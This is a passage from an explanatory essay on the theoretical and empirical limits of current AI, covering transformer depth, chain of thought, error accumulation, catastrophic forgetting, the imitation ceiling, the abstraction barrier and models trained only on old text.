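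n × log₂ n > H × (d + 1) × p

- n is the number of people in each list.
- H is the number of attention heads, the parts of a layer that each gather information from the prompt separately.
- d is how many numbers each head outputs.
- p is the number of bits in each of those numbers.

The proof uses three imaginary people. Grace knows who everyone's mother is, Faye knows everyone's job, and Xavier has to answer the question about John. Grace can tell Xavier that John's mother is Helen. But Faye and Grace cannot talk to each other, so Faye does not know which job Xavier will need and has to send him the whole list. There are n^n possible lists, so this takes n × log₂ n bits. In a single layer, only H × (d + 1) × p bits can pass from Faye's part of the prompt to the position of the answer. If that is too few, two different lists will look the same to Xavier, and he will sometimes answer wrongly.

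For a layer with 96 heads that each output 128 numbers of 16 bits, the right-hand side is about 198,000 bits, so the theorem applies only to lists of more than about 14,400 people. With 30,000 people, the layer must get at least 18.5% of questions wrong. A person answering after one reading of such a list would do far worse.

The theorem also covers only one layer, while large models have dozens, and a second layer can look up the mother's job once the first has identified her. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the result breaks down for multiple layers. They suspect that deeper models have the same weakness, but their only evidence is a few examples of wrong answers from early-2024 models. They also prove, assuming some standard conjectures, that deeper transformers cannot reliably solve several kinds of logic problem in one pass, and they call results of this type "mere warnings".

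### Writing the steps down

Chain of thought lets a model carry out more steps in sequence than its layers allow in a single pass, because the model reads back what it has written. In the cup puzzle, it can write "C B A D E" after the first swap, take that line as input, and apply only the next swap. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) explains that once a result is written down, the next pass starts from it with every layer available again. A list of 10,000 swaps then takes 10,000 written lines, but no pass has to perform more than one swap.

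Experiments agree with the theory. Li and colleagues trained small transformers on shuffles of five objects. The models solved the task with a chain of thought, but without one their accuracy was mostly about 20%, the same as guessing one of the five objects. In experiments by He and colleagues, small models were right every time on sequences of up to 128 shuffles when they wrote out each intermediate result. When the researchers replaced those results with meaningless filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%, no better than guessing among the 60 possible arrangements. Models that wrote out only some of the intermediate results also did no better than guessing.

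So extra time helps with a task like this only if the model uses it to write down something the next step needs. The same seems to be true of real mathematics. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, deleting the chain of thought lowered the scores of four open models by 52 to 60 percentage points. Shuffling its sentences made almost no difference, presumably because one of them still stated the answer. Scrambling its tokens lowered scores as much as deleting the whole chain.

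Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the length of the chain affects what a transformer can compute. The chain adds very little if its length grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, so that doubling the input adds a fixed number of steps. If the chain grows in proportion to the input, a transformer can follow the five cups and run any other process with a fixed number of possible states. If the chain can grow as any fixed power of the input's length, a transformer can solve exactly the problems in P, those an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proof uses a transformer that carries out one step of a Turing machine, a simple idealised computer, for each token it writes.

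This shows that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, study models that learn from short chains and then have to write longer ones. They prove that, for standard transformers with a fixed vocabulary, theoretical guarantees of success at longer lengths are possible only for problems that constant-depth circuits could already solve. One difficulty is finding the right place in a long chain. If cup 3 has changed hands forty times, the chain contains forty statements about cup 3, and the model has to pick out the latest.

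The proposed remedy changes the model's notes in two ways. Each item gets its own label, and the model writes "A became E" instead of just "E", so it can work out the current value by counting the changes. Small transformers trained on sequences of up to 30 items then handled shuffles about 1.7 times as long with labels alone, and did better with both methods. Labels also helped three existing language models without extra training. The guarantee for chains of any length requires unlimited labels, which no real model has, but real models can only read inputs of limited length anyway.

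Tools help even more. A computer system is Turing complete if it can run any program, given enough time and memory. *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents* (2026) shows that a fixed transformer with finite precision is not Turing complete, but an agent that combines such transformers with an external memory and simple tools is. For the cup puzzle, a model can write and run a ten-line program that tracks a million swaps without a mistake.

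Fixed depth therefore limits only models that answer in a single pass, and leading models have not had to work that way for some time. Even without generating text, a model can gain depth by running the same layers repeatedly. *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts* (Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues, 2025) calls this design a looped transformer. Truly sequential tasks still take more time, since He and colleagues also prove that no training method can fit them into a fixed number of passes. People have much the same problem, as few of us could follow a hundred swaps without a pencil and nobody could do it at a glance.

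### Do small errors ruin long tasks?

A long chain of thought gives a model more chances to go wrong. In 2023 Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, argued that this dooms any model that generates its answer one token at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the answer has n tokens, then

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With e = 0.001, or one bad token in a thousand, the chance of getting through 10,000 steps is about one in 20,000. LeCun concluded that only a major redesign could fix the problem. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) also derived results on how errors accumulate when a model repeats an approximate step. In its experiments, the language models of the time got rapidly worse at long multiplication and logic puzzles as the number of steps grew.

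LeCun's arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that a model can never recover from a mistake. An answer can include two abandoned attempts and still end in a valid proof. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the rate of lasting errors falls from 0.001 to 0.00001, and the chance of getting through the same 10,000 steps without a lasting error rises to about 0.90. The formula also treats every token as equally risky, although most tokens in an answer are easy to get right and many of the others don't matter much.

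Catching 99% of errors is realistic when software tests or a proof checker can expose them, but much less so when a market analysis starts from a mistaken assumption and no later evidence contradicts it. So the argument still partly applies to work with poor feedback, where AI's record is also weakest.

Measurements of task length show how e has changed. METR, a research group that evaluates AI agents, times skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks, then estimates the task length at which a model succeeds 50% of the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) put this length at about 50 minutes for the best model of early 2025 and found that it had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. By early 2026, METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was more than ten hours, though this was very uncertain because the test contained few tasks long enough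 to be hard for the model.

If a model is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, a 50% success rate on 50-minute tasks means a failure rate of about 1.4% per minute. A 50% success rate on ten-hour tasks means about 0.12% per minute. On this rough calculation, the failure rate fell about twelvefold in a year, even though the models still generated one token at a time. LeCun's formula describes what happens at a given error rate, but it gives no reason to expect that rate to stay the same from year to year.

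The same calculation shows why a long 50% horizon can be misleading. In *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), the philosopher Toby Ord pointed out that a constant failure rate fitted METR's early data fairly well. At a constant failure rate, a model that completes ten-hour tasks half the time would be 99% reliable only on tasks that take a person less than nine minutes. Ord also noticed that people's success rates seemed to fall more slowly than models' as tasks got longer, perhaps because people are better at correcting earlier mistakes.

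Many long jobs consist of parts that an agent can check separately, so one failure does not spoil the rest. Genewein and colleagues list, among recent achievements, a run in which AI found and validated nearly a thousand security flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and drafted patches for them. If a few of those patches were wrong, the others would still be useful.

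### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

The most famous evidence for a collapse on long problems is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer, on four puzzles whose size is easy to adjust. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one disc at a time, without putting a larger disc on a smaller one. Moving n discs takes at least 2^n − 1 moves. The other three puzzles involved jumping checkers, ferrying people across a river and rearranging stacks of blocks.

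Ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models on small puzzles, but the reasoning models did better on medium ones. Beyond a certain size, both kinds scored zero. The reasoning models wrote less as the puzzles approached that size, although they were well below their output limit. Putting the correct method for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made little difference.

Alex Lawsen soon replied in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a short paper that listed an AI model as a co-author. The river puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of people and a boat for three, yet the test counted these cases as failures. Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of space to list all the moves, and showed that they did well with 15 discs if they could write a program to produce them. He later said the reply had begun as a joke and contained mistakes.

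The objection to the river puzzle is clearly right, but the argument that the models ran out of space is weaker. Ten discs take 1,023 moves. At roughly ten tokens per move, that is about 10,000 tokens, far fewer than the about 64,000 the models could use. Accumulating errors are a better explanation. To get 1,023 moves in a row right even half the time, a model must average fewer than seven mistakes per 10,000 moves.

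Most people would also make a mistake if they had to write out 1,023 moves without a board. Marcus, who thought the Apple paper very damaging, replied that we should expect machines to be more reliable than people at such tasks. That expectation is reasonable, but a system can fall short of it and still surpass human intelligence. When a model can write a program instead, it solves the puzzle in a way most people could not.

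Newer models still have this weakness to some degree. *An Experiment on the Simulation of Deterministic Turing Machines* (Lima, Slaviero and Haeusler, 2026) tested how well four models, including GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, could simulate 116 randomly generated Turing machines in writing. Accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, though some models did notably better than others. Accumulating errors are thus a problem for the whole current paradigm, as they are for people. But the version of the problem that LeCun considered unfixable applies only to a model that cannot go back and correct itself.

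### Are neural networks too rigid?

The remaining complaint is that a finished network cannot adapt. *The AI Race* (Sublime, 2024) argues that this makes neural networks a poor basis for AGI. A network's input and output layers are fixed, and changing them means training it again from scratch. Training needs a goal that can be expressed as a smooth mathematical function, because gradient descent works by calculating slopes. When a network trains repeatedly against copies of itself, each round brings less improvement, until progress stops.

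Sublime's best example is AlphaStar, a DeepMind program that beat professional players at the video game StarCraft II in 2019. At first it could play only one of the game's three factions, and only on maps it had seen in training, whereas even a beginner can cope with a new map.

Having fixed inputs and outputs is a less serious limitation than it sounds. Text is a fixed format, but a model can use it to write programs, operate other software and describe almost anything. People's inputs and outputs, their senses and muscles, are also fixed. Engineers can sometimes add a new kind of input without training a new model from scratch. For example, they have taught existing language models to interpret pictures by attaching a separate image network and training mainly the connection between the two.

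Sublime's claim about smooth goals does not apply to reinforcement learning. A proof checker, for example, either accepts a proof or rejects it, so its result has no slope. The training program instead adjusts the probabilities of the model's choices, which do have slopes, so that choices leading to accepted proofs become more likely.

Sublime assumes diminishing returns instead of proving them, by representing learning ability as a function and stating that it falls to zero as the number of examples grows. Even if that is true for any one network, it is no reason to think that improvement stops below human level. AlphaGo Zero, another of Sublime's examples, learned Go entirely by playing against itself and was far beyond every human player after about 40 days.

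### Why new learning erases old knowledge

Sublime also says an AGI would need long-term memory to avoid repeating mistakes. The critics have a stronger case here. Erden (2025), in *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity*, argues that a major limitation of modern AI is that it destroys old knowledge when it learns something new. Researchers usually call this *catastrophic forgetting*. Erden dislikes the term because it suggests that unused memories slowly fade, when in fact new training overwrites them.

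A network with two weights is enough to show how this happens. Its output is w₁ × x₁ + w₂ × x₂, where x₁ and x₂ are the inputs.

1. The network has learned that the inputs (1, 1) should give 2. Its weights are w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 1, so it is right.
2. A new example arrives: the inputs (1, 0) should give 3. The network outputs 1, which is too low.
3. Gradient descent asks which small changes would reduce this error. Raising w₁ would help. Changing w₂ would make no difference, because its input is 0.
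4. Training therefore raises w₁ until it reaches 3, and leaves w₂ at 1. The new example is now right.
5. On the old inputs (1, 1), the network now outputs 3 + 1 = 4 instead of 2. It has lost what it knew.

In step 3, the training program measured only the error on the new example, so the old one did not affect how the weights changed. Yet w₁ = 3 and w₂ = −1 would fit both examples, giving 3 for the new inputs and 2 for the old ones. Erden makes the same point about large networks, which can learn several tasks well if they train on all of them together.

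A language model has billions of weights, and each one affects its output on many subjects. If a company trained its model only on this month's legal documents, the model could get worse at chemistry, even though nothing in those documents contradicted any chemistry.

### What can engineers do about it?

The simplest remedy is *replay*, which mixes old examples with the new ones. In the two-weight network, alternating between the two examples leads to weights that satisfy both. Erden objects that replay avoids the problem without solving it. An agent that works in the world for years would have to store and revisit more and more old examples, until replay required an impractical amount of computing or each example came up too rarely to prevent forgetting. This is a serious concern for a robot that meets millions of different situations, but much less so for a company that trains a new model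 every few months and keeps its data anyway.

Another approach protects the weights that matter most for old tasks. The training program estimates how much each weight contributes to what the network already does and penalises changes to the important ones. Engineers can also freeze the whole network and train a small set of additional weights for each new task. Erden objects that such methods tend to rely on clear boundaries between tasks or a signal identifying the current task, which are missing in real settings such as a new job.

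A model can also pick up a new task without any change to its weights. If a prompt includes the rules of an unfamiliar card game and a few sample hands, a good model can play it. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. It is quick and erases nothing, but it lasts only as long as the material remains in the input. Erden argues that it isn't really learning, since nothing in the system changes permanently. That seems too strict, because an agent can save its notes to a file and use them to do better on its next job.

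Notes have limits too. GPT-6 Astra did much worse on the games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could carry forward only its notes and not its earlier reasoning. Some skills are also very hard to put into words. In *Why I Don't Think AGI Is Right Around the Corner* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines teaching the saxophone to a series of students. Each student tries once and is sent away, and the next starts from written notes about what went wrong. No student would learn to play this way, however good the notes were.

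Recent research has made progress on changing the weights while losing less of what the model already knew. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2025), Lin and colleagues taught a model new facts and then tested it on questions it could answer before. Its score on those questions fell by 89% after ordinary training, and by 71% when they trained only a small set of additional weights. Their own method stores knowledge in many memory slots and updates only those that the new facts use much more than other text does. With that method, the model learned as many new facts as it did with the other methods, and its score on the old questions fell by only 11%.

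*Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld et al., 2026) uses a model as its own teacher. The method first gives the model an example of how to do a new task, which it can follow temporarily through in-context learning. It then trains the same model to respond the same way without the example. Because the training uses the model's own responses, it changes the weights less. A single model learned several skills one after another without getting worse at the earlier ones.

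Learning a few skills in sequence is still far from learning through years of work. Nobody has yet shown a leading model that keeps learning from everything it does for months, retains what is useful and remains reliable. A company that has tested a model for safety may also not want its weights to change once customers are using it.

Of the defects critics have raised, forgetting is the one most clearly tied to the current paradigm as companies now run it. People forget things too, but a doctor who learns Italian does not lose the ability to read an X-ray. The two-weight example shows that the cause is training on new data alone rather than a limit on what a network can hold, and no theorem rules out a better procedure. Models with fixed weights have surpassed the best mathematicians, so the defect does not keep AI below human level in every field. It matters most in jobs where a newcomer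 needs a year to become useful and most of what they learn is not written down.

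## Can a system trained on human work go beyond it?

Most of what a language model knows comes from text that people wrote. If a system that learns by copying people can become as good as they are but no better, AI might stop near human level. The limit would then lie in the training data, and a better network design would not remove it.

### Why imitation might set a ceiling

Pretraining rewards a model for predicting what people write, whether or not it is true. Suppose 60% of the people who answer a question get it right and the other 40% all make the same mistake. The standard training penalty is −ln q, where q is the probability the model gave to the answer that actually appeared. A model that gives the right answer a probability of 0.6 gets an average penalty of about 0.67. A model that gives it 0.99 gets about 1.85, because its penalty is large whenever the text contains the mistake.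 The best possible predictor therefore gives the right answer 60% of the time, the same rate as the people it learned from.

A model that perfectly imitated everyone's writing would have a wider range of expertise than any one person, since it could write like a cardiologist, a tax lawyer or any other specialist. Predicting text can also be harder than writing it. Suppose someone multiplies two very large prime numbers, then writes down the product followed by the primes. The writer only had to multiply, but a model has to factorise the product to predict the primes. Real models are far from perfect predictors, though, so these examples don't show that imitation alone would take them past experts.

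### Averaging out mistakes

A model can do better than its sources if it always gives its most probable answer. In the example above, it would be right every time, because it would in effect be taking a majority vote among the writers. If 101 independent judges are each right 60% of the time, a majority of them is right about 98% of the time.

Zhang and colleagues called this effect "transcendence" in 2024 and demonstrated it in chess. They trained transformers on games by players rated no higher than 1,000, which is beginner level. When the models strongly favoured their most probable moves, they played at a level of about 1,500. Beginners blunder in different ways, so the models give each blunder a low probability.

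Averaging does not remove mistakes that people share. If each judge is right only 40% of the time because most of them believe the same myth, a majority vote of 101 judges is right about 2% of the time, which is much worse than a single judge. A vote also cannot produce an answer that nobody proposed, so combining the diagnoses of many mediocre doctors might match those of a good doctor but would not discover a new disease.

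### Search and self-play

Another way past the ceiling is for a system to generate better examples than the ones it started with. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program from 2017, did this for chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi:

1. A neural network looks at a position and estimates which moves are promising and who is likely to win.
2. A search program uses these estimates to explore what might happen next. It usually finds a better move than the network's first choice.
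3. The system plays whole games against itself in this way, and the rules determine who won.
4. Training adjusts the network to predict the moves that the search chose and the results of the games. The next search then starts from better estimates.

AlphaZero started with only the rules of chess and saw no human games, yet it surpassed every human player. Grandmasters have since copied some of its ideas, such as advancing a pawn at the edge of the board early to hem in the opponent's king.

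Genewein and colleagues suggest that language models could improve in a similar way. A model that spends extra computation on a question often finds a better answer than its first attempt, and developers can train the next model to give that better answer straight away. However, they note that today's models soon stop benefiting from extra computation, which limits how much better each new set of training examples can be. Games also suit this kind of training unusually well because a computer can simulate them exactly, millions of times, and always determine who won, whereas nobody can simulate lawsuits realistically on that scale.

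### Rewards from a checker

Reinforcement learning with an automatic checker more directly removes the need to match human answers. If the proof checker Lean accepts a proof, the model is rewarded, even if the proof looks nothing like human work. The new proofs of 2026 show that this can work, so a strict version of the imitation ceiling is no longer plausible in mathematics.

The method can only reinforce what a model already does occasionally. If a model finds a correct proof once in 1,000 attempts, then 10,000 attempts give the training program about ten successes to reward. If it succeeds once in a trillion attempts, those 10,000 attempts will almost certainly produce nothing to reward. Human text therefore still matters a great deal, because training on it can make successes frequent enough to reward. Starting with easier problems also helps, since a model that has mastered them may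 occasionally solve a harder one.

So learning by imitation does not limit AI to the level of its sources when a computer can judge the results. Someone who believes in such a limit could still object that a proof uses concepts people invented and a formal language people designed.

### The abstraction barrier

The *abstraction barrier* is the hypothesis that systems trained on human concepts cannot form fundamentally new ones from raw data. Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed it, and Genewein and colleagues, who include Lerchner, treat it as one possible obstacle on the way from AGI to ASI. The reasoning is roughly as follows:

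1. A symbol such as "force" means something only because somebody has connected it to things in the world.
2. A computer manipulates symbols according to rules, and that alone does not connect them to anything.
3. Making the connection takes an agent that experiences the world.
4. So a computer can combine the concepts it has inherited, but it cannot discover a basic new one.

If this is right, AI looks superhuman because it is very fast and remembers a great deal, and its rapid progress on tests shows mastery of knowledge people have already defined. Genewein and colleagues imagine a modern model trained on text that contains only the science known before Newton, but in the same quantity as today. They think it highly improbable that the model could reason its way to general relativity without calculus, universal gravitation or electromagnetism.

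The third step needs the most support. Lerchner's paper, *The Abstraction Fallacy*, is mainly about consciousness. It argues that the nature of computation rules out conscious machines, however good the engineering, according to PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026). Even if that is true, it would not show that computers can't find a useful new way to classify what their cameras record. Networks trained on photographs already develop detectors for edges and textures that nobody specified. These concepts are modest compared with energy or entropy, but they come from pixels, not words.

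The thought experiment is also a weaker objection than it seems, because no human has passed its test either. Einstein could use calculus that others had invented and a theory of electromagnetism that Newton did not have. Genewein and colleagues acknowledge that it took the whole of society thousands of years to reach our present understanding.

#### How far can recombination go?

Even if the barrier is real, AI might still go far beyond human results by combining known concepts, because so many combinations are untried. A mathematician who knows 200 techniques well can form about 20,000 pairs of them, while a model that knows 20,000 techniques can form about 200 million. Most pairs are useless, but a model that is good at choosing which ones to try, and has a checker to test them, could find far more useful ones than any person.

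AI already seems to be going beyond the human work it was trained on. In May 2026, AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős. *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破* ("Can AI achieve 'Einstein-style' scientific breakthroughs?"; 张, 2026), a Chinese newspaper article that draws on a feature in *Nature*, quotes Sendhil Mullainathan, a computer scientist at MIT, who calls the result genuine conceptual progress. Mullainathan says the AI introduced some small new abstractions but mostly brought together ideas from the existing literature.

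That is evidence against a strict barrier, if small abstractions count. Even a strict barrier would be unlikely to stop AI at human level, because most human experts never introduce a basic concept in their careers. By the three-part test, the barrier might keep AI below the most original scientists in history, but it would leave plenty of room to surpass everyone else.

The barrier could also slow AI down without stopping it. A new physical concept has to make correct predictions, and the experiments that test them take time. Genewein and colleagues point out that chemical reactions run at their own speed, and that nobody can accurately simulate a new organism over long periods. If further progress depended on such concepts, AI might improve only as fast as laboratories can test its ideas.

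### Can language models jump?

Tom Zahavy, also at Google DeepMind, makes a more specific version of the argument in *LLMs can't jump* (2026). He starts from the philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce's distinction between three kinds of reasoning. Suppose you know that rain makes streets wet, and you see that it is raining. You can conclude by deduction that the street is wet. If you didn't know the rule, you could learn it by induction, from seeing many streets get wet in the rain. And if you wake up to a wet street, you may infer that it rained in the night. This is abduction, which means proposing an explanation for something surprising. The explanation can be wrong, since a street cleaner could also have wet the street.

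Zahavy argues that language models have mastered induction and are quickly mastering deduction, but cannot make the abductive "jump" that science sometimes needs. His example is general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Newton's theory already fit the observations of the time extremely well. Experiments had confirmed, to about one part in a billion, its assumption that all bodies fall at the same rate. Its one known failure was that it could not explain a tiny drift in Mercury's orbit, which astronomers had attributed to an undiscovered planet. A system that learns by reducing its prediction errors would have had almost no errors to reduce.

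Einstein started from the thought, in 1907, that a person falling from a roof would not feel gravity. He also imagined a physicist in a closed lift that accelerates through empty space. Dropped objects would all seem to fall to the floor at the same rate, as they do on Earth. He concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally the same thing, which is known as the *equivalence principle*. Zahavy thinks Einstein found it by simulating a bodily experience, which a model trained on text has never had. He suggests giving AI interactive simulated worlds where it could run such experiments, for example by cutting the lift's cable and observing what happens.

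Zahavy concedes that a modern model could plausibly have derived general relativity from Einstein's assumptions. In 1912 and 1913 Einstein and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann came very close to the right equations, but they rejected them because of a mistake and lost two years. Zahavy thinks current systems could catch errors like that. He also limits his proposal to the physical sciences, so the mathematical results of 2026 do not refute it.

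#### Evidence for and against the jump

An experiment with simulated planets supports Zahavy. 张 reports that Mullainathan and colleagues gave a model many virtual planetary systems that followed Newton's laws, to see whether it would find the law of gravity. The model learned from the data, but it arrived at a different wrong law for each system. So a model can predict orbits without understanding them. Human astronomers had the same problem for over a thousand years, when they predicted the planets' positions fairly well using circles upon circles, with the Earth at the centre.

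Other evidence suggests that Zahavy's claim is too strong. He says that ARC's grid puzzles require an abductive leap, because two to five examples are too few for statistical learning. Faisal reports that the winning score in the annual ARC-AGI-2 competition rose from 24% in 2025 to 91% in 2026. Zahavy could reply that these puzzles do not involve imagined physical experience, but then the ability AI lacks would be much narrower than abduction.

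Einstein probably also had an error to work on. In Newton's theory, gravity acts instantly at any distance, which conflicts with Einstein's own 1905 theory, in which nothing travels faster than light. Zahavy accepts that this conflict motivated Einstein and that an AI could plausibly spot it in the literature. A contradiction between two theories does not appear as a prediction error during training, but an agent could still find it by reading both theories and reasoning about them.

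Not every jump requires bodily experience, either. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, give the example of Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter and radiation exchange energy only in fixed amounts, E = hν, where ν is the frequency and h is a constant. They stress that the older theory predicted an infinite amount of radiation. Historians generally think that this troubled Planck less than the need to justify a formula he had already fitted to new measurements. On either account, he was working with equations rather than bodily experience. Balani and Panda also cite another reply, that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations from quantum theory and special relativity, without the thought experiment about a lift.

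Balani and Panda propose that something else is missing. They think a system gives up a failing rule only if its errors carry a physical penalty for it, which a model with fixed weights never incurs. They cite results in which a model's accuracy fell from 100% to 17% as the tasks got harder, while the spread of its answers stayed about the same. That would be a serious weakness, since a scientist who never notices when a problem is beyond them will not look for a new theory. But it is hard to see why the penalty has to be physical, since Planck's wrong equations took no more energy to write down than the right one.

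### What makes a new concept worth having?

It would be easier to settle these disputes if there were a clear test for a new concept. Cao and Yang (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Representations*, offer one based on length. A new concept π is worth adding for a family of tasks F if

L(π) + Σ L′(f) < Σ L(f), summed over every task f in F

- L(π) is the length of the concept's definition.
- L(f) is the length of the shortest solution to task f that a search with a fixed budget can find without the concept.
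- L′(f) is the same length once the concept is available.

Suppose a definition takes 60 symbols and shortens each of 20 proofs from 100 symbols to 90. It adds 60 symbols and removes 200, so it is worth having. Cao and Yang add that a really valuable concept must also make possible some tasks that were too hard before. For instance, multiplication saves a lot of writing, but it also allows calculations that nobody would finish by repeated addition.

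Machines can already create new concepts in a small way. A program called DreamCoder solves programming tasks and adds recurring pieces of code to a library that it uses for harder tasks. But people choose its tasks and decide what counts as success. Fixed tests that are easy to run have helped AI a great deal in mathematics, but Cao and Yang argue that they may undervalue a new concept because its benefits come later, in problems that nobody has yet thought of. The concept of entropy, for example, would have scored badly on any test designed before anyone needed it.

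This explains well why reinforcement learning might produce many proofs and few new theories, but it is less convincing as a limit on AI alone, since people cannot foresee which concepts will matter either. Cao and Yang think human science copes partly because many curious researchers pursue ideas with no obvious use. An AI company could do something similar by letting many agents keep their own unproven ideas, though it would have to fund a lot of work that leads nowhere.

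*Mathematics for and by Human Cognition* (Aenugu, 2026) describes a test by Zeng and colleagues (2026) of whether GPT-2, a language model from 2019, could come up with the idea of zero after training on language. It could not, but it learned the idea quickly from a few examples. One would expect roughly the same of a person, since many civilisations had arithmetic for centuries without treating zero as a number, while schoolchildren pick it up in a lesson. GPT-2 is also tiny by current standards, so its failure is weak evidence about today's models.

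Aenugu suggests that machines may invent fewer concepts because they need them less. People can hold only a few things in mind and find long calculations tedious. John Napier wrote that he developed logarithms to escape "the tedium of lengthy multiplications". Grouping ideas also saves effort. Someone who sorts 10,000 items into nested groups of ten can find one by checking at most 40 options, ten at each of four levels, instead of 10,000. A machine that can easily check all 10,000 has less reason to sort them. If Aenugu is right, engineers could encourage abstraction by limiting a model's memory or time, though they could also lift those limits at will.

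### Models that know only the past

The most direct way to test whether AI can go beyond its sources is to train a model only on old text, then see whether it can find something that people discovered later. In 2026 several teams built such "vintage" models. The table compares three of them with an ordinary small model on two sets of multiple-choice school science questions, which are unrelated to the ARC puzzles. Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) measured the scores in *A Language Model from 1913*. Guessing would score about 25%.

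| Model | Text up to | Parameters (weights) | Tokens of text | Easier questions | Harder questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-1900 | 1900 | 3.3 billion | 22 billion | 36.7% | 23.9% |
| TypewriterLM | 1913 | 7.2 billion | 54 billion | 43.3% | 27.9% |
| Talkie-1930 | 1930 | 13 billion | 260 billion | 55.8% | 35.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 2025 | 4 billion | about 36 trillion | 77.4% | 51.6% |

#### GPT-1900

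Michael Hla, an independent researcher, built GPT-1900 to see whether a model without modern physics could arrive at quantum mechanics and relativity. According to the model card *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla trained the model on old text in general, then on physics texts, then on answering questions, and finally by reinforcement learning on observations that contradict nineteenth-century physics. One was the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The sixth version scored 0.58 on the project's physics test, and a later version did better, but the card gives no scale or human score for comparison.

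Hla also gave the model Einstein's thought experiment with the lift. 张 reports that the model occasionally produced an interesting idea, such as that light breaks up into many independent pulses. This is close to Einstein's 1905 idea that light comes in packets. But the model did not develop it, and most of its answers failed. It often imitated the style of old physics without connecting the observations.

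Even the good answer is hard to interpret. Isaac Newton had already proposed that light consists of particles, so the idea was available in old books. The training data may also have included modern material. Another of the project's model cards, *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, notes that the standard base model's training data included some text from after 1900, and describes a stricter version without it. The last stage of training could also have introduced modern knowledge, since anyone who designs rewards for reasoning about the photoelectric effect today knows what conclusion the reasoning should reach.

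#### Talkie-1930

Talkie-1930 is larger, and *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) reports a better-controlled comparison. The researchers also trained a "modern twin" with the same design and amount of computation, but on text from the web. The twin did better on average. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap, and the two models were similar at basic language and arithmetic.

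In one test, the old model had to write programs in Python, a language created 60 years after the model's training text ends. The prompt contained a few example programs, and the model had 100 attempts at each task. It did far worse than modern models. Each correct program was either a single simple line or a small change to an example. For its best result, the model was shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. This is a very small step beyond the training data, but it suggests that the model had grasped that decoding reverses encoding. Levine and colleagues found that performance on the test improved slowly as vintage models got larger.

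Leaks were a problem here too. Talkie could name the president of the United States in 1936 and give a few details about the Second World War and the division of Germany. Leaks can happen when an old document has the wrong date or a modern introduction that a filter misses.

#### The 1913 model

Luo and colleagues were stricter with TypewriterLM. They removed library stamps, web addresses and editors' notes from the old texts, and trained the model to answer questions using responses built almost entirely from words in the original documents. They then measured how well the model predicted descriptions of 2,344 historical events. It predicted events after 1913 less well than earlier ones, while an ordinary modern model showed little difference. This is good evidence that the filters mostly worked, but the test measured the model's knowledge rather than its ability to make discoveries.

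#### Why the failures are hard to interpret

These models are all far too weak to show what the current paradigm can do. On the harder school questions, GPT-1900 did no better than guessing. A student with the same result would be unlikely to discover relativity, but that wouldn't show that no student could. Qwen3-4B is only slightly larger than GPT-1900 but was trained on more than 1,600 times as much text, which suggests that GPT-1900 is limited more by a shortage of data than by its number of weights. Some of the gap between their scores may also come from modern wording in the questions.

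Old text is scarce, and its quality is poor because it has to be scanned from paper and scanning software makes many mistakes. Levine and colleagues found that, for the same amount of computation, models trained on scanned text learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on versions typed by people. Simple cleaning of the scanned text raised this to about 70%.

The selection of texts is an even bigger problem for physics. Scientific papers from the Royal Society make up 0.13% of TypewriterLM's training data, and nearly all the rest is books. All the text is in English, whereas Einstein and many of the physicists he learned from published in German. The model was therefore trained on very little of the physics literature it would have needed to build on.

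### Could AI rediscover general relativity?

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, proposed the best-known version of this test at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. He suggested training a model on everything people knew up to 1911 and seeing whether it could arrive at general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. *The Einstein Test* (Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues, 2026) proposes assessing AI more generally by whether it can independently rediscover breakthroughs.

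A pass would be impressive, but its significance would depend on the cut-off date of the training texts. Einstein published the equivalence principle in 1907, and in 1911 he used it to predict that gravity bends light. So a complete set of texts up to 1911 would already contain the jump that Zahavy considers impossible for a language model. The remaining work would be closer to the part he thinks a model could plausibly do. A 1906 cut-off would be a much better test of his claim and of the abstraction barrier.

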